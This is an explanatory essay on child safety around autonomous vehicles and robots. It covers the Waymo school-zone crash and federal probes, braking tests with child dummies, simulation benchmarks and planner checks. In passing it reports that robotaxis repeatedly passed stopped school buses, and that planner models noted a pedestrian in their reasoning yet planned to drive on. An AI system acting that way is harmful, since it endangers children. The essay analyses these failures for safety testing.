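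*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses this imaginary driver, known as NIEON, who is unimpaired and always watches the danger. Engineers fitted the model's response times to those of real drivers who were watching the road. They can make the model respond faster or slower by changing one setting, much like picking a driver from a different percentile of the population. So the 14 mph depends partly on how quick a driver Waymo chose to model, though it probably gives a fair picture of how much quick reactions help. With the running case's brakes, the whole gap between 14 and 6 mph comes from braking about a quarter of a second earlier.

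### Caution before the child appears

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks this is the wrong comparison. He objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible but leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. A careful driver would expect a child to run out from between cars at drop-off time. He also points out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

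Waymo's own figures support him. Braking distance is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed, which is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph and 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. A car doing 15 mph, with the same brakes and reaction time, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared the same distance ahead. With the running case's brakes and reaction time, even the slower human driver in Waymo's figures would have stopped in time from just under 13 mph.

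That doesn't prove the car was driving badly. It was travelling 8 mph below the limit, and a child who stepped out a metre closer would have been in danger even if the car had been going 15 mph. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Both men may be right, because a car can drive more carefully than the average driver and still not carefully enough for the street it is on.

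The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. NHTSA lists other warning signs, including a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The stated scope covers how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted limits and what the car did after the impact, but not whether the car should have steered.

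There are good reasons for that emphasis. Once the girl was visible, the car had well under a second to act. A queue of vehicles stood on its left, and other children may have been on the pavement to its right. Only its speed could have made a large difference, and the software had set that earlier. NHTSA also looks for defects shared by a whole fleet, in this case about 3,067 vehicles. A rule that sets too high a speed near schools affects all of them every school day, whereas the exact layout of this crash may never recur.

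NHTSA asked follow-up questions, which appear in Waymo's reply, about how often each car had driven through a school zone, how the company maps those zones and sets speeds there, and how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children. The public copy of the reply omits the answers, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the car treated drop-off time as a reason to slow down.

Neither federal investigation seems to have finished. The NTSB has not announced a probable cause. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November 2026 in Claims Journal, mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

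### Other cases near schools

That report was mainly about a second problem, Waymo's cars passing school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. The company had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to change the software. NHTSA is now checking whether the change worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the change was complete. Schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

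More caution by the software would not have prevented all of these. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case in which the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A maker that plans to refer doubtful cases to a person therefore has to test the person as well as the software.

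NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petition includes three links to video footage as support. The agency opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition, and has not found that the allegation is true.

Despite these cases, Waymo's overall record is good. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. That is strong evidence about ordinary driving, although the institute also says federal monitoring of automated vehicles needs improvement. But an average over millions of miles can't show how a car behaves in the few hundred metres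 around a school, where children are most likely to run out.

### Braking tests with child dummies

A maker can test much of this before any child is at risk. The simplest test uses a soft child-sized dummy on a moving platform. A US rule adopted in 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, with an original deadline of September 2029. In its child test, a dummy runs out at 5 km/h from behind two parked vehicles while the car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. The car passes only if it does not touch the dummy. The standard also checks for false alarms, and the car must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or for parked vehicles on either side of its path.

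Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe for consumers, runs a similar test at up to 60 km/h with a dummy the size of a seven-year-old. Because the result is a rating, a car can earn partial credit. Under the scoring in use before an overhaul in 2026, a car tested above 40 km/h earned its points if it slowed by at least 20 km/h. A car tested at 60 km/h could therefore earn points and still hit the dummy at 40 km/h, a speed at which the meta-analysis curve gives a 13% risk of death.

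A car that passes the test at 50 km/h may still hit a running child. Suppose the dummy travels 2 m from where it is hidden to the middle of the car's path. At 5 km/h that takes 1.44 s, in which the car covers 20 m, so it has enough room to stop. A child running at 10 km/h takes half as long, which leaves the car only 10 m, too little to avoid hitting the child.

The dummy also moves in a straight line at a steady speed. Real children hesitate, turn back or drop a ball, and they vary in size, clothing and posture. More importantly for the Santa Monica case, the tester sets the car's speed, so neither test measures how the car would have approached the parked vehicles on its own. A car that speeds past schools can therefore get the same result as one that slows down for them. The tests also give the car nothing to swerve into, so they can't show which of two obstacles it would hit.

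A maker could add that choice to a track test by placing foam dustbins beside the dummy. In the running case, swerving is safer for the child than braking only if the swerve fails less than about once in 15 attempts. A car that fails that often would complete 44 swerves in a row less than 5% of the time, so 44 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence that the car fails less often than that. The maker would need separate runs for wet roads, worn tyres and a full load.

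### Simulating rare cases

Track tests can't cover very rare failures. To show with the same confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one encounter in a million, a maker needs about three million encounters without a failure. Only simulation can supply that many. It can also repeat one encounter with a slightly shorter child, a slightly wetter road or software that is a tenth of a second slower, which no tester could do precisely on a street.

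The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Artificial images may be easier or harder to interpret than real ones, and simulated pedestrians often follow a script whatever the car does. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) reduced the first problem by editing real camera recordings. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the path of a moving vehicle, 0.5 to 2 s ahead, and changed nothing else apart from the shadow. Any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes must therefore come from the inserted object.

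Most of the six models tested, which turn camera images into a path, hardly reacted. The four models trained on the collection that the main test scenes came from cut their speed at impact by less than 2 km/h on average when they failed to avoid a collision. Even in the best result for any model, with a pedestrian standing 2 s ahead, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Excluding cases where braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented a collision barely changed how much the models improved.

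An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so poor visibility was not the explanation. Two of the models also write out their reasoning, which often mentioned the pedestrian, but the plan was still to drive on. After brief extra training on edited scenes, another model learned to brake hard, including in unedited real scenes.

The results show that a model can score well on standard driving tests and still lack a response that any driving instructor would insist on. They don't predict how often a robotaxi would hit someone, because Theodoridis and colleagues tested research models and scored a single four-second plan from each. A real car replans many times a second and may have a separate emergency brake.

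### Checking what the planner puts first

On the main set of scenes, the models improved their plans least for crossing pedestrians and most for stationary cars, the opposite of what we would expect if they ranked people above property. This does not prove that the models gave cars more weight than people, because the scenes did not involve a choice between the two, and a stationary car is larger and easier to predict than someone walking. The method could test this directly by placing a child on one side of the road and a row of dustbins on the other.

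The maker can test a planner that has explicit costs or rules by changing one fact in the running example and checking that the decision changes only when it should. The table lists the correct results for two of the planners discussed earlier.

| Change | Planner that minimises expected harm (deaths only) | Planner with strict priority for people |
|---|---|---|
| A museum piece replaces the dustbins | Stops swerving and hits the child | Still swerves |
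| The chance that the shape is a child rises from 0.5% to 2% | Starts swerving | Swerves at both |
| A wall replaces the dustbins, and the occupant's risk of death rises from 1% to 3% | Stops swerving | Depends on how it ranks risks to different people |

Such checks take little effort and catch mistakes. Pickering and Burnham's published cost function for hitting a barrier appears to have two weights swapped. If their software contained the same error, a deeper crumple between grades 3 and 4 would *lower* the cost. A test that increased the impact speed slightly and checked that the cost did not fall would have found the error.

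Like a model checker's proof, these checks assume the planner's facts are correct, so a planner can pass them all and still hit a child its sensors have missed. They also can't show that the intended order is good. In the first row of the table, hitting the child is a correct result for a planner that minimises expected harm, and a maker who finds that unacceptable has found a problem in the specification rather than the code.

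### A security robot and a toddler

Slower robots have hit children too. In July 2016, a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The robot was about 1.5 m tall and weighed about 136 kg, more than twice as much as the delivery robot in Paez-Granados and Billard's crash tests. The boy's parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot. He had minor injuries.

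Knightscope apologised but gave a different account. It said the boy ran towards the robot, which veered to avoid him, and he then ran backwards into its side. The company said the robot then stopped, while the parents said it kept going.

On either account, stopping earlier would have been better. At walking pace, a wheeled robot can stop in less than a metre. It stays upright without power and rarely has traffic behind it. Veering requires predicting where a toddler will go next. A stationary robot can still hurt a child who runs into it, but it adds no speed to the collision and can't roll over a foot.

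Designers can therefore program such a robot to stop whenever something that might be a person comes within about a metre. This rule is very simple because the robot doesn't have to tell a child from an object. The drawback is that children will soon discover they can make it stop.

### When stopping is not safe

The same rule works less well for a car. KQED reports that a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency services lifted the car. Waymo said the passenger had opened the door while the car was moving. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo car in Denver stopped suddenly in the street and three vehicles behind it crashed, though the police blamed one of the human drivers.

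Moving after a collision can be far worse. In 2023, a driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A car that has just hit somebody needs to locate that person before determining whether to move, which is one reason for NHTSA to examine what Waymo's car did after the impact.

A drone can stop by hovering while it has power. If it shuts off its motors 30 m above the ground, it falls for about 2.5 s and lands at up to 24 m/s. A drone flying forwards at 10 m/s also travels about 25 m during the fall, so it may land on a playground that was not beneath it when the motors stopped. At 2 kg it would carry about 590 joules, more than twice what the child in the running case absorbs from the car. Its software should therefore keep whatever control it still has and steer towards empty ground.

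A two-legged humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall over. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a stiff rod, its head reaches the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 m/s, which is faster than the car is moving when it hits the child in the running case. From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 s. That may be long enough for the robot to turn away from a toddler and towards a glass cabinet, provided its designers have given the toddler priority and its sensors have located the toddler. It would be safer for the robot to stay more than its own height away from small children, or to kneel when one comes near.
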